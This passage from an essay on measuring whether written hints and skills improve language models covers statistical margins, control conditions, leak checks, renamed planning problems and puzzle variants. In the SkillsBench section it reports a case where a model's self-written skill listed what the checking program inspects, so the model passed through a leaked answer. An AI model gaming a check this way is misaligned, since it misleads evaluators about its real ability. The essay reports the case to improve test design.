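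The companion experiment weakens the conclusion that Hu and colleagues draw from the notes. They argue that small models struggle to integrate abstract knowledge and may treat it as "distractive noise". But records of past games are not abstract, and they hurt the 1.5B model too. Any long addition to the prompt, whatever its content, may make such a small model play worse. The experiment would then show how large a model must be to tolerate extra text, which is less interesting than how large it must be to understand concepts. A comparison with an irrelevant text of the same length would help test this, but it is missing.

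### Two opposite size patterns

In the abstract, Hu and colleagues write that "conceptual understanding is scale-emergent and benefits larger models", meaning that the ability appears only once a model is large enough. This fits the results on the games but not those on the six tasks, where the smaller models gained more. Hu and colleagues acknowledge this when they discuss the six tasks, but they do not reconcile the two patterns. A reader who sees only the abstract would expect the table to show larger gains for larger models.

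The most obvious difference is that the 1.5B model played the games but did not attempt the six tasks. It might have lost points there as well, in which case the gains would rise from 1.5B to 7B or 14B and fall afterwards. This would explain why only the games showed harm, but the two experiments would still conflict. Both included the 7B, 14B and 32B models, and over that range the average gain in the six tasks fell from 0.032 to 0.017 while the benefit in the games grew. Both results could hold if the gains peak at different sizes for different tasks, but then "benefits larger models" is true only for some tasks. Hu and colleagues could have done both missing runs, since they used the 1.5B and 72B models in other experiments in the same paper.

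The 72B model may well have gained less partly because it was given its own hints, which could not contain anything its parameters did not already hold. But the gain had already fallen by almost half at 32B, even though the 32B model was given hints from a model more than twice its size. The direction of the pattern is therefore the same without the 72B results.

The games also provide a counterexample, in which the 32B player benefited from notes written by its own model when playing against a copy of itself. More recent tests of "skills", written instructions that an agent can consult while it works, make this result look unusual. *SoK* (2026), a survey, cites a benchmark in which skills that models wrote for themselves lowered the pass rate by 1.3 percentage points on average. *Skill∞* (2026) reports pass rates on the same benchmark of 45.5% without a skill, 42.9% with a self-written one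 and 56.4% with one that people had curated. The benchmark uses long practical jobs rather than board games, so the comparison is loose. The 32B player may have gained because Qwen2.5 models don't reason at length before they act, and the notes gave it a plan it would not otherwise have made. A tester could check this by asking the player without notes to write its own plan first.

The two experiments also used different scores. A win rate depends on the opponent, and equal improvements in skill do not always produce equal changes in it. A standard way to model this is the Bradley–Terry formula:

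$$P(\text{win}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s - o)}}$$

Here $s$ is the player's strength and $o$ is the opponent's. Suppose notes add 0.5 to a player's strength. A player that used to win half of its matches now wins 62%, a gain of 12 points. One that used to win 10% now wins about 15%, a gain of 5 or 6 points. Weak players could therefore seem to benefit less than strong ones from the same help.

However, this effect almost vanishes with the baselines that Hu and colleagues give. The same addition raises the 1.5B model in checkers from 0.30 to 0.41, and the 32B model in Stratego from 0.60 to 0.71. The formula also cannot make help look like harm, because a stronger player always wins more often. Partial credit is a more plausible influence. A hint that helps a 7B agent with the first subgoal raises its progress rate, but a player that opens a game well and then loses scores nothing. This could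 hide a small model's gains in the games, but it would not explain why the 1.5B model did worse.

No single difference in the set-up therefore resolves the conflict. The patterns are easier to reconcile if a hint helps only when it contains something the model lacks and the model can use it. Larger models lack less, which makes gains fall with size, but they can also use more of what they are given, which makes gains rise. In the six tasks, the hints were probably general advice, much of which a larger model would already have learned. In the games, a player had to judge over many moves when the advice applied, and the smallest model may not have been able to. This account is a conjecture, and it does not easily explain the 32B player's gain from its own notes. It could be tested with hints that state a rule no model could have learned in advance, from which stronger models should gain more.

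### Hints for models of 2026

No one appears to have repeated either experiment on 2026 models. Ning, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test, in *Witness*. They built grid puzzles in which an agent must draw a path from start to goal that obeys rules the agent has to discover by trial. For each of eight games, they wrote a "rule card" stating the true rules in plain language and put it in the prompt. For comparison, they used a text of the same length that gave general advice on observing and testing but no rules.

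Their score compares the agent's number of actions with that of people who also had to work out the rules. For a solved level it is

$$\min\left(\left(\frac{\text{human actions}}{\text{agent actions}}\right)^2,\ 1.15\right)$$

and an unsolved level scores 0. An agent that needs twice as many actions as a person gets 0.25. The total runs from 0 to 100, with more weight on later levels. Each model played the first five levels of the eight games five times, or 40 runs.

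| Model | No extra text | General advice | Rule card | Runs with all five levels solved (no text → rule card) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 8.0 | 9.1 | 10.1 | 5 → 6 of 40 |
| Qwen3.8-27B after reinforcement learning on other puzzles | 15.9 | 20.2 | 47.7 | 7 → 31 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 59.9 | 63.6 | 97.8 | 30 → 40 of 40 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63.7 | 68.8 | 98.6 | 25 → 40 of 40 |

The two strong models, from Anthropic and OpenAI, gained about 30 points or more over general advice, while the 27B model gained one point. Ning and colleagues conclude that discovering the rules was a major difficulty for Opus 5, while the 27B model also had trouble acting on rules it had been told. This matches the prediction and is the opposite of the size pattern in the six tasks.

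The score is biased towards agents with the rule card, since they can skip the experiments that people had to make. But the card did more than save actions, because the models also solved every level in more runs, reaching 40 out of 40 for both strong models. The models differ in much besides size, so these figures cannot separate the effects of size and training.

The second row of the table partly does this. Ning and colleagues trained the same 27B model by reinforcement learning on 22 other games from the same environment, none of which had the same full set of rules as a test game. The model's gain from the rule card over general advice rose from 1 point to more than 27. This gain may understate what the trained model could do, because in 57% of its calls it reasoned about the rules for so long that it ran out of space before giving a plan. Since the model's size did not change, size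 alone does not determine whether a model can use a stated concept. A threshold such as "14B and above", taken from one model family in one year, is unlikely to hold for models with different training.

*TextCraft* (Artiles, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) is a newer study that also uses a game. Each side in this text-based strategy game gathers resources, builds an army and tries to destroy the other's bases, and every player's prompt contains the rules. A stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, wrote handbooks for Claude Haiku 4.5, which had finished last of 18 models in a tournament. With a handbook that Sol wrote from the rules alone, Haiku won none of its games against Claude Sonnet 5. With handbooks that Sol wrote after reading Haiku's games against scripted opponents, Haiku won 50% of its games against Sonnet.

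The rules-only handbook is close to what Hu and colleagues gave their players, because in both a model turned rules into strategy without having seen any play. Artiles and colleagues found that this handbook gave cautious advice on every mechanic, such as expanding "only when rich and secure", and left Haiku to judge when that was. The handbooks based on games all gave one concrete plan, with six to eight workers and an early barracks. The researchers suggest that weaker models do better with a specific plan than with broad advice, which would also explain why a request for "strategic principles" produced notes that hurt the 1.5B model. However, Haiku had already lost all ten of its tournament games against Sonnet, so a win rate of zero could not show whether a handbook did harm or helped slightly.

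Even with good handbooks, the two models that received them rarely beat Claude Opus 5, which adapts to its opponent. Haiku never did, and GPT-5.6 Luna did only twice. Artiles and colleagues conclude that a strong model can give a weak one a strategy, but not the ability to adapt it.

Hints can also help far more than they did in the six tasks. *SkillsBench* (2026), the benchmark of written skills behind the pass rates above, covers 87 tasks and 18 combinations of model and software. Curated skills raised the pass rate by 16.6 percentage points on average, and by between 4.1 and 25.7 points for individual combinations. In an earlier round of results that *SoK* cites, Claude Haiku 4.5 with skills passed 27.7% of the tasks, while the larger Claude Opus 4.5 without them passed 22.0%. In that comparison, the skills made up for the difference in model size, which the 72B model's hints did not do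 on average. The most likely reason is that a curated skill can contain a procedure the model doesn't know, whereas the problems that Hu's team chose may have involved few such procedures.

A strong model can benefit from text on ALFWorld, even though the 72B model gained nothing there. In *SkillOS* (2026), one model learns by reinforcement learning to maintain a collection of skills for another model that acts. On ALFWorld, this training added 9.5 points when the acting model was Gemini 2.5 Pro and 7.9 when it was Qwen3-8B. These gains are relative to an untrained model maintaining the collection, so they do not measure what the first skill adds to an acting model that has none. Still, the stronger acting model gained slightly more, while Hu's larger models gained less than the smaller ones on the same task.

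## Checking that a gain is not noise or a leaked answer

A language model chooses its words partly at random, so it can complete a chore on one attempt and fail it on the next, and its test score can change between identical runs. A tester has to show that a hint raised the score by more than this random variation. The tester also has to show that the gain came from the concept, because a hint that gives away part of the answer raises scores too.

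### Error margins

Suppose a model would win a share $p$ of its matches in the long run, and a tester watches $n$ of them. The standard error is the typical distance between the share the tester sees and $p$:

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

Each cell of the game experiment by Hu and colleagues had 20 matches. At a win rate of 0.5 the standard error is 0.11, and the observed rate falls within 1.96 standard errors of the true rate about 95% of the time. When two cells are compared, the squares of their standard errors add, so the standard error of the difference is 0.16 and its 95% margin is about 0.31 either way. If the strategy notes had no effect, chance would still produce a gap of 0.2 or more about one time in four. The four changes for which Hu and colleagues give figures, all from the companion experiment with records of past games, range from 0.19 to 0.30. Only the largest,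 from 0.6 to 0.9, comes close to ruling out chance on its own, because the margin shrinks as win rates move away from 0.5.

By the same arithmetic, the margin on a difference in ALFWorld scores is at most about 0.11, assuming the standard 134 chores, a score of 0.3 and independent runs. The reported gain for the 7B and 14B models was 0.02. The true margin may be smaller because the scores include partial credit. An average of 0.3 could mean that 30% of attempts succeeded completely or that every attempt got about a third of the way, and scores vary much less in the second case. The six-task table gives neither error margins nor the number of episodes, so a reader cannot work out the actual margin.

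| Comparison | Attempts per condition | Score | Largest 95% margin on the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| One game | 20 | 0.5 | 0.31 |
| Six games together | 120 | 0.5 | 0.13 |
| Planning problems | 60 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| ALFWorld | 134 | 0.3 | 0.11 |
| ScienceWorld | 211 | 0.3 | 0.09 |

To find out how many episodes a test needs, the tester picks the smallest gain worth detecting, $d$, and calculates

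$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times 2p(1-p)}{d^2}$$

For $d = 0.02$ and $p = 0.3$, this comes to about 8,200 episodes per condition. The 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 0.02. Without it, the formula would give about 4,000 episodes, where the margin of error equals the gain, so the test would miss the gain half the time. ALFWorld's standard set has 134 chores, so reaching 8,200 episodes would take about 61 attempts at each. Those repeats would measure the effect on these chores precisely but add no evidence about other chores.

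### Running the same episodes in both conditions

Some chores are much easier than others. If the two conditions use different chores, one may happen to get more of the easy ones, and the formula above allows for that. When both conditions use the same chores from the same starting states, the differences in difficulty mostly cancel out:

$$\text{SE of the difference} = \sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)(1-\rho)}{n}}$$

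Here $\rho$ is the correlation between a chore's scores in the two conditions. If $\rho$ is 0.8, the ALFWorld margin falls from 0.11 to 0.05, and detecting a gain of 0.02 takes about 1,650 episodes instead of 8,200. To estimate $\rho$, a tester only needs to run the baseline twice on the same chores.

When chores are scored pass or fail, only those whose result changed are evidence of whether the hint helped. A gain of 0.02 on 134 chores is about three chores. Even if the hint turned three failures into passes and no passes into failures, chance alone would produce a result that lopsided one time in four, as often as three coin tosses all land the same way. The hint would have to turn six failures into passes and no passes into failures, a gain of 0.045, to bring that probability below the usual 5% threshold. A single run over 134 chores therefore cannot confirm a gain of 0.02 in success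 rate. It might confirm a gain of that size in progress rate if many chores each improve a little.

### Twenty-one rises and no falls

The hints raised 21 of the 24 scores in the six-task table and lowered none. If hints did nothing, each score that changed would be equally likely to go up or down, and all 21 would go up about once in two million times. The average gain over all 24 scores is 0.0225. This is good evidence of a small positive effect, even though no single score would be convincing on its own.

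The cells are not independent, so the odds are much less extreme than they look. Four models from one family attempted the same tasks with the same hints. A hint that happened to suit the test items, or a clearer prompt layout in the hint condition, would raise all four scores. If each task is counted once, scores rose on six tasks out of six, which happens by chance one time in 64, or one in 32 if six falls would have been equally surprising.

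The lack of falls also suggests how large the noise was. If every cell were as noisy as independent ALFWorld runs can be, a true gain of 0.02 would show up as a fall about one time in three, and the table should contain about eight falls. The real noise was probably smaller, as it would be with partial credit and the same episodes in both conditions. Trying several hints and reporting the best would also produce a table without falls. Hu and colleagues don't describe doing this, but a tester can rule it out by choosing the hint on practice tasks and then not changing it. In the same paper, Hu and colleagues repeated a different experiment, on worked examples in the prompt, 20 times and reported the spread. Doing the same for the hints would have settled most of these doubts.

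### Solving a task once and solving it every time

Repeated runs also show whether a model solves a task reliably. If a model answers 97% of questions correctly on a single try, and the tester then counts only the questions it gets right five times out of five, how far the score falls depends on whether the model fails the same questions each time or different ones.

If a model has a 97% chance of answering each question correctly, it will get all five independent tries at a question right 86% of the time, even though it can answer every question. If it always fails the same 3% of questions and gets the rest right, that figure will be 97%. A tester can tell the two cases apart by checking whether the model fails the same questions on each try.

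Consistency matters when testing hints because a hint can improve a model without raising its average success rate. Suppose one model solves the same 60% of tasks every time, while another has a 60% chance of solving any task on each attempt. Both average 60%, but if a task counts only when the model solves it three times out of three, the first scores 60% and the second about 22%. A hint that turned the second model into the first would be very useful, even though the average would not change.

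### Control conditions for a hint

A gain that passes these checks could still be unrelated to the concept. Rerunning the same episodes with other texts in place of the hint tests for this.

| Text in the prompt | If it helps as much as the hint | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant text of equal length | The hint's content made no difference | The content mattered. If this text lowers the score, the hint also had to make up for the harm that extra length does |
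| A wrong concept | The model gained from a nudge to think about rules, whichever rules they were | A fall below the baseline suggests that the model followed the text. No change suggests that it ignored the text |
| A hint by the tested model | The model already had the concept and gained from writing it out | The other writer supplied something new, or put it more usefully |
| A hint whose writer never saw the test items | The original hint was probably general | The original hint probably contained information about those items |

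The wrong concept is most useful when it predicts a particular wrong answer. In one of the island puzzles above, B is a knave under the ordinary rule and a knight under the swapped one. If the hint gives the swapped rule and the rule is stated nowhere else, a model that uses the hint will answer "knight". That answer is better evidence that the model used the hint than a lower score, which could come from confusion. Wrong texts also do harm in practice, as Jung and Jung found when inadequate plans turned an agent's gains into losses.

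A tester can check for a leaked answer by first searching the hint for names, numbers and positions from the solution. "The egg is in fridge 1" is a leak, but "food is often in the fridge" is general knowledge. A search will miss a paraphrase, so it also helps to give the model the hint and the question without the clues. A three-by-three logic grid has 36 possible solutions, so a model that gets well over one in 36 right this way has received part of the answer from the hint.

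Another check is to swap the hints between puzzles. General advice about logic grids should work just as well on any grid, while a hint written for one grid will lose its effect on others. This would settle whether Hu and colleagues' 72B model wrote one hint per kind of task or one per puzzle.

### Curated and self-written procedures

*SkillsBench*, the benchmark of written skills, has the most detailed design of this sort. Each of its 87 tasks runs three times with the skill and three times without it, each time in a fresh copy of the same software environment, and a program checks the result. Across the 18 combinations of model and software, the average score rose from 33.9% without skills to 50.5% with them, a gain of 16.6 points.

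The paper calculates its error margins with the standard-error formula above, using 261 attempts per condition, which gives ±6 points at a pass rate of 50%. But the three attempts at each task tend to succeed or fail together, and if they always did, the margin would be about ±10 points. The smallest gain, 4.1 points for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, could therefore be chance, but gains of 20 points or more are too large to be explained that way.

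Noise can easily look like a finding in results for single tasks. Skills lowered the pass rate on 13 tasks, by at most 7.4 points. Each task had 54 attempts per condition, so the largest drop was four attempts, well within chance. The researchers read transcripts and found plausible reasons for the losses, such as a skill that prescribed an unnecessarily heavy method, but the scores alone do not establish that those skills did harm. The largest gains are much harder to attribute to chance. On a flood-risk task, the curated skill named the statistical distribution that the US Geological Survey uses, and successes rose from one attempt in 54 to 37.

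The design favours skills, because reviewers rejected tasks on which skills made no measurable difference and the researchers chose skills from the top quarter of their own quality ratings. They call this an "optimistic scenario", so the 16.6-point gain is not an estimate of what a typical written procedure adds to a typical task. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) ran 84 of the tasks under less helpful conditions. Scores dropped substantially when the agent had to choose which skills to load instead of being told, and again when distracting skills were mixed in.

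To prevent leaks, *SkillsBench* also forbids a skill from containing a task's file names, constants, expected outputs or the exact commands that solve it, and an automated check looks for these before a person reviews the task. It is still hard to separate leaks from legitimate help. The habits that the researchers identified in the ten most helpful skills include stating the exact file format that the checking program inspects and the property that it tests for. Such details can be general expertise about a kind of task, but they also help an agent pass this particular check.

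For three of the combinations, the model wrote its own skills. It read the task in one session and wrote a procedure without solving it, then attempted the task with that procedure in a fresh session.

| Model | No skill | Self-written skill | Curated skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

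In 10 of 12 audited attempts with GPT-5.5 and Gemini, the solving session never opened the self-written skill, so the skill's content cannot explain those outcomes. With Opus, writing the procedure sometimes used up the effort that the task needed. The results are therefore not clear evidence that models cannot write down what they need to know.

When the agent did use a self-written skill, it could inherit a mistake. One skill for calculating an object's mass from a 3D scan insisted that the measurements were in millimetres. Both solving attempts accepted this and were wrong by a factor of a thousand, with every other step correct. This works as an accidental wrong-concept control, and it shows that the agent followed the text. (The researchers later changed the checking program to accept the millimetre reading as well, so the task itself was ambiguous.)

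The clearest success for a self-written skill came from leaked answers. On a web-app repair task, Opus passed every time with its own skill and never with the curated one. But Opus had written its skill inside the environment used for the test, and the skill listed the app's faulty components and every element that the checking program would inspect. A control in which the tested model writes its own hint therefore has to hide the test items from the model while it writes. Otherwise, the control mixes the effect of writing the hint with the effect of seeing the test.

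These losses of 8.1 to 11.5 points are not comparable with the 1.3-point loss that *SoK* reports from an earlier release. According to *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026), the current set shares 79 tasks with an earlier set of 86, and some of those have new instructions, skills or environments.

### Knowledge drawn from earlier attempts

*MemCo* (Liao, Liu et al., 2026) tested written knowledge on the planning problems ALFWorld and ScienceWorld. Agents first attempted practice tasks, and a program turned their transcripts into short records, such as "find a water source, clean the object, put it in its destination". The program removed details of particular rooms from the records it shared between agents. The test tasks were separate from the practice tasks, and the records did not change during the test, which guards against leaks. The program selected up to ten relevant records for each decision,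 so the text in the prompt, unlike a concept hint, changed from step to step.

The program also guarded against noise when it chose which records to share. It scored each record by a cautious lower estimate of how often it held true, and kept those above 0.35. A record that held true in one episode and never failed scores only 0.27. After two such episodes it scores 0.43 and enters the shared memory.

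The table compares these agents with agents that had no stored memory. Each figure is the mean accuracy over three runs, with the standard deviation.

| Model | Planning problems | ALFWorld, familiar layouts | ALFWorld, held-out layouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 44.4 ± 3.5 → 53.0 ± 1.5 | 60.3 ± 4.7 → 84.2 ± 2.3 | 46.3 ± 3.8 → 82.8 ± 2.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 57.8 ± 2.6 → 55.6 ± 1.5 | 28.6 ± 3.1 → 40.3 ± 3.1 | 35.7 ± 2.8 → 50.0 ± 2.9 |
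| Qwen3-32B | 76.3 ± 0.4 → 78.9 ± 1.6 | 79.7 ± 1.4 → 96.6 ± 1.8 | 79.7 ± 1.8 → 97.5 ± 1.5 |

The ALFWorld gains are several times larger than the spread between runs. On the planning problems, only the 4B model's gain is clearly more than noise; three runs are too few to tell whether GPT-4o-mini's loss or the 32B model's gain is real. Clearer gains on ALFWorld make sense, because a planning prompt already contains every rule, while an ALFWorld agent has to know how household chores are done. The spread covers repeated runs on one set of tasks, so it does not measure how much the gain would vary on another set.

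Liao and colleagues' results also show that more text alone cannot explain the gain. With Qwen3-32B, they put ten retrieved records in the prompt without adapting them to the current decision. This version used more text than the full system but scored 10.7 points lower on familiar layouts and 16.1 points lower on held-out ones. They did not report a run with irrelevant or false records, which would have shown how closely the agents followed what they read.

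In ScienceWorld, the same model's success rate rose from 13.8% to 30.5%, while its progress score rose only from 79.8 to 82.9. A rival memory system scored 91.3 on progress but completed 21.7% of the tasks, so a tester who looked only at progress would have picked the system that completed fewer tasks.

### Stating a concept and using it

A self-written hint also assumes that a model which can state a concept can use it. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, tested this directly. They begin with why exams work for people. Let $f^*$ be the correct interpretation of a concept, a function that labels every relevant example as valid or invalid, and let $\mathcal{F}_h$ be all the interpretations that people actually hold. A set of questions $S$ is a "keystone" if it is a smallest set for which

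$$f \in \mathcal{F}_h \ \text{ and } \ f(x) = f^*(x) \text{ for all } x \in S \quad \Rightarrow \quad f = f^*$$

No person gets all of $S$ right while misunderstanding the concept, because people misunderstand things in a few regular ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few questions are enough to reveal the mistake. Models may misunderstand in ways that no person does, and then a perfect score on $S$ doesn't show that they understand the concept. Mancoridis and colleagues call such cases potemkins, after the fake villages.

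"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" treats a correct definition as evidence that a model understands a concept, then tests whether the model can use it. The paper covers 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. Seven models from 2024 and early 2025 defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. For the concepts they had defined correctly, the models then had to judge whether an example fitted, produce an example under given constraints, and edit one so that it did or didn't fit. They got about 28% of the yes-or-no judgements wrong (reported as 0.55, on a scale where guessing scores 1) and failed 40% of the time on each of the other two tasks. GPT-4o, for example, explained the ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, wrote lines that did not rhyme, and then correctly said that they did not.

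DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model in the group, had the lowest failure rate on judging examples (0.47) but tied for the highest on editing (0.52), so long written reasoning did not close the gap. The framework assumes that a person who can define a concept can use it. That is reasonable for a haiku but doubtful for one of the tasks, spotting a psychological bias in a stranger's post. The researchers also graded the definitions themselves. The models are old, too. In the *Witness* grid puzzles of 2026, the two strongest models solved every level in all 40 runs once they had the rules in writing.

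When testing hints, the tester should ask the model to state the concept before giving it any. If the model states the concept incorrectly and the hint raises its score, the hint probably supplied missing knowledge. If the model states the concept correctly but still fails the task, a hint that repeats the definition adds little, and the tester should try one that sets out the steps for applying the concept.

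## Testing on logic puzzles and planning problems the model has not met

A logic puzzle or planning problem can state every rule a solver needs, so a model's failure on one is not due to missing facts about the world. Testers can make such a problem new by renaming its symbols, changing a rule or condition, making it longer, or moving to another planning domain or notation. These changes have very different effects. One strong model from early 2026 performed almost as well when researchers replaced every name in its planning problems with a random string. A small model that had learned ten planning domains through fine-tuning solved no problems in two others.

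### Renaming the symbols

Renaming suits planning problems because changing the names in a PDDL domain file, which holds the action rules, doesn't change what the file means. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025, revised 2026) used renaming to test seven language models. They generated 45 new problems in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, 360 in all. Some plans run to more than 1,000 steps, and the Blocksworld problems have up to 477 blocks, compared with at most five in PlanBench, a benchmark that many earlier studies used.

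Each prompt contained the domain file, the problem file, worked examples from two other domains and a checklist of common mistakes. The models had one attempt per problem and no tools. A program called VAL checked every plan against the rules, and any valid plan counted, however long. For comparison, three classical planners, programs that search through possible sequences of actions, had 30 minutes per problem. Because every prompt included the domain file, the study measures how well models use a symbolic concept but can't show how much the concept improves their results.

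Corrêa and colleagues then replaced the names of all actions, predicates and objects with random strings. The rule for picking up a block would become something like this:

```
(:action xq7
  :parameters (?v)
  :precondition (and (mz4 ?v) (rk1 ?v) (pd9))
  :effect (and (vt2 ?v)
               (not (rk1 ?v))
               (not (mz4 ?v))
               (not (pd9))))
```

A classical planner solves the same problems as before. A language model can no longer use what it has read about hands and blocks, and must work out from the file that `xq7` makes `vt2` true and `pd9` false. The table gives the number of problems solved out of 360.

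| Solver | Ordinary names | Random names | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | −6% |
| Scorpion Maidu (planner) | 234 | 234 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | −13% |
| DecStar (planner) | 227 | 227 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | −26% |
| LAMA (planner) | 204 | 204 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 | −12% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | −41% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | −100% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 | none |

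Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 11 more problems than the best planner, Scorpion Maidu. This lead of 3 percentage points is smaller than the 95% margin on such a difference, which is about 7 points if the runs are independent. The lead also depends on one domain, Childsnack, which is about making sandwiches for children with allergies. Gemini solved 44 problems there and the planner 23. Over the other seven domains, the planner is ahead by 211 to 201. In Miconic, where a lift carries passengers between floors, the planner solved all 45 problems and Gemini 36. In Rovers, which is about coordinating vehicles on another planet, the planner solved 31 and Gemini 16. "Rival", in the paper's title, describes these results better than "outperform", in its abstract. The planners also need far less computing power, typically seconds on one processor core, while the models need clusters of graphics processors.

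Gemini 3.1 Pro's loss of 14 problems after renaming could be partly noise, since it solved four more Transport problems with random names than with ordinary ones, and Gemini 3 Pro solved four more in Blocksworld. The losses of 53 for GPT-5 and 64 for DeepSeek-R1 are too large to explain that way. Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote much more reasoning for the renamed problems and sometimes reached its limit of 65,536 tokens, so it may have failed some problems only because it ran out of space.

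A model can recognise a famous puzzle even when its names are replaced with random ones. In its written working, which Google's models show, Gemini 3.1 Pro often identified Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a warehouse, from the structure alone. Corrêa and colleagues found that it consistently recognised Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport, and never recognised Childsnack, Miconic, Rovers or Spanner. Adding up their results for each set of four gives the following.

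| Model | Domains that Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised (ordinary → random names) | Domains it did not recognise |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 104 → 97 | 141 → 134 |
| GPT-5 | 73 → 43 | 132 → 109 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 50 → 12 | 107 → 81 |

Gemini lost seven problems in each set. If it had mainly been recalling familiar domains, it should have lost far more on domains it did not recognise. The comparison is imperfect because the two sets differ in other ways. Childsnack and Spanner, for instance, have repetitive plans, which language models handle well whatever names are used.

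GPT-5 lost 41% of the tasks it had solved in the domains that Gemini recognised and 17% in the others. DeepSeek-R1 lost 76% and 24%. Perhaps the ordinary names had helped these models recall methods they had learned for well-known puzzles. Floortile and Sokoban may also need more search, leaving the models less capacity to interpret strange names. The totals are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

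Renaming can lower accuracy on small problems too. Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026), in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, renamed the predicates of Blocksworld a few at a time, using problems solvable in at most 12 actions. The share of valid plans fell from 67.5% with no predicates renamed to 40.0% with all renamed. The shortest solutions stayed the same, and the model never refused a problem. It wrote more malformed actions and more actions that the rules did not allow at that point.

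### Whether language models can plan

Several influential studies had concluded that language models cannot solve such problems. Kambhampati's *Can LLMs Reason and Plan?* describes their apparent planning as "universal approximate retrieval". On this view, a model trained on much of the web produces something close to solutions it has seen instead of searching for new ones. Renaming the terms in a problem tests this directly, because retrieval should fail without the familiar words. PlanBench, which Kambhampati and others built soon after GPT-3 appeared, includes a renamed version of block-stacking called Mystery Blocksworld, and early models did very badly on it.

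In *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024) tested o1, an early large reasoning model (LRM) from OpenAI, on the same benchmark. They found that o1-preview made real progress on the renamed problems, but its scores fell as plans grew longer, while a classical planner solved every problem. They concluded that the gains were neither general nor robust. They do not appear to have published a reply to Corrêa and colleagues, so this seems to be their latest view.

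Results have improved quickly since then. GPT-3.5 solved none of the 360 problems. GPT-4.1 solved 20, but none when the names were random. GPT-5 solved 205, and 152 when the names were random. Corrêa and colleagues think the likely cause is GPT-5's training on problems that require reasoning, although the three models also differ in many other ways.

The retrieval account fits GPT-4.1, which solved nothing once the names were changed. It fits Gemini 3.1 Pro badly, because that model solved 134 renamed problems in domains it did not seem to recognise. A defender of the account could reply that Gemini may have recognised a domain such as Rovers without naming it in its written working. Gary Marcus, another critic of language models, recalls in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs* (Communications of the ACM) that Kambhampati has argued for years that reasoning models' written working is less than people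 take it for.

The models may also be recalling methods instead of whole solutions. In Blocksworld, Gemini often put every block on the table and then built the goal from scratch, a well-known strategy that works for any number of blocks and needs almost no search. Most people would give a student credit for using it. But a test of whether a model can use a new symbolic concept needs a domain for which no published method exists. All eight of these domains come from a public competition in 2023, and the test kept their action rules while using new problems and names.

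A different objection is that models often fail questions about single steps. *ACPBench Hard* (Kokel et al., 2026) asked models, for example, which actions are possible in a given state, and with a few exceptions every model scored below 65%. A model with such a score could still plan well, because a plan needs only one possible action at each point, and the model can choose that one without being able to list the rest.

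The strongest language models can now plan, but their gains are still uneven. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all 45 problems in Spanner but only 16 in Rovers. A language model also does not guarantee that its plan is valid, so anyone who uses one still needs a program like VAL to check the plan.

### Changing a rule or a condition

Unlike renaming, changing a rule or condition can make a remembered answer wrong, so it is a better test of whether the model has used what the prompt states. In an early example, Xie and colleagues found near-zero accuracy on island puzzles with flipped roles.

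Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, kept the rules of famous puzzles but changed a condition so that the answer became obvious. In one of the original puzzles, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. When two chameleons of different colours meet, both turn into the third colour. The task is to work out whether all of them can end up the same colour.

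They cannot, and the proof takes some thought. A meeting between a purple and a yellow chameleon changes the counts like this:

$$(P,\ Y,\ M) \rightarrow (P-1,\ Y-1,\ M+2)$$

The difference between $P$ and $Y$ stays the same, and the other two differences change by 3. The same holds for any other pair, so a difference always changes by 0 or 3. For all the chameleons to share a colour, the other two counts must both be zero, so their difference must be zero. The starting differences are 2, 2 and 4, and steps of 3 can never bring any of them to zero.

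Malek and colleagues wrote an easy version, which they call an "unpuzzle", of each of 97 well-known puzzles. The chameleon unpuzzle starts with 15 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. The purple and yellow chameleons can pair off and turn maroon, which leaves them all the same colour. For 64 of the unpuzzles, they also wrote a version with the same logic in a new story. In the new chameleon story, there are 31 Spurs fans, 31 Arsenal fans and 49 Chelsea fans, and when fans of two different clubs meet, both switch to the third club.

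| Model | Original puzzles (97) | Easy versions (97) | Easy versions (64) | Easy versions in a new story (64) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93.8% | 62.9% | 55% | 66% |
| o3 | 87.6% | 74.2% | 75% | 80% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 87.6% | 59.8% | 67% | 73% |
| o1 | 86.7% | 59.8% | 50% | 59% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 77.3% | 48.5% | 55% | 63% |
| GPT-4o | 75.3% | 19.6% | 33% | 52% |

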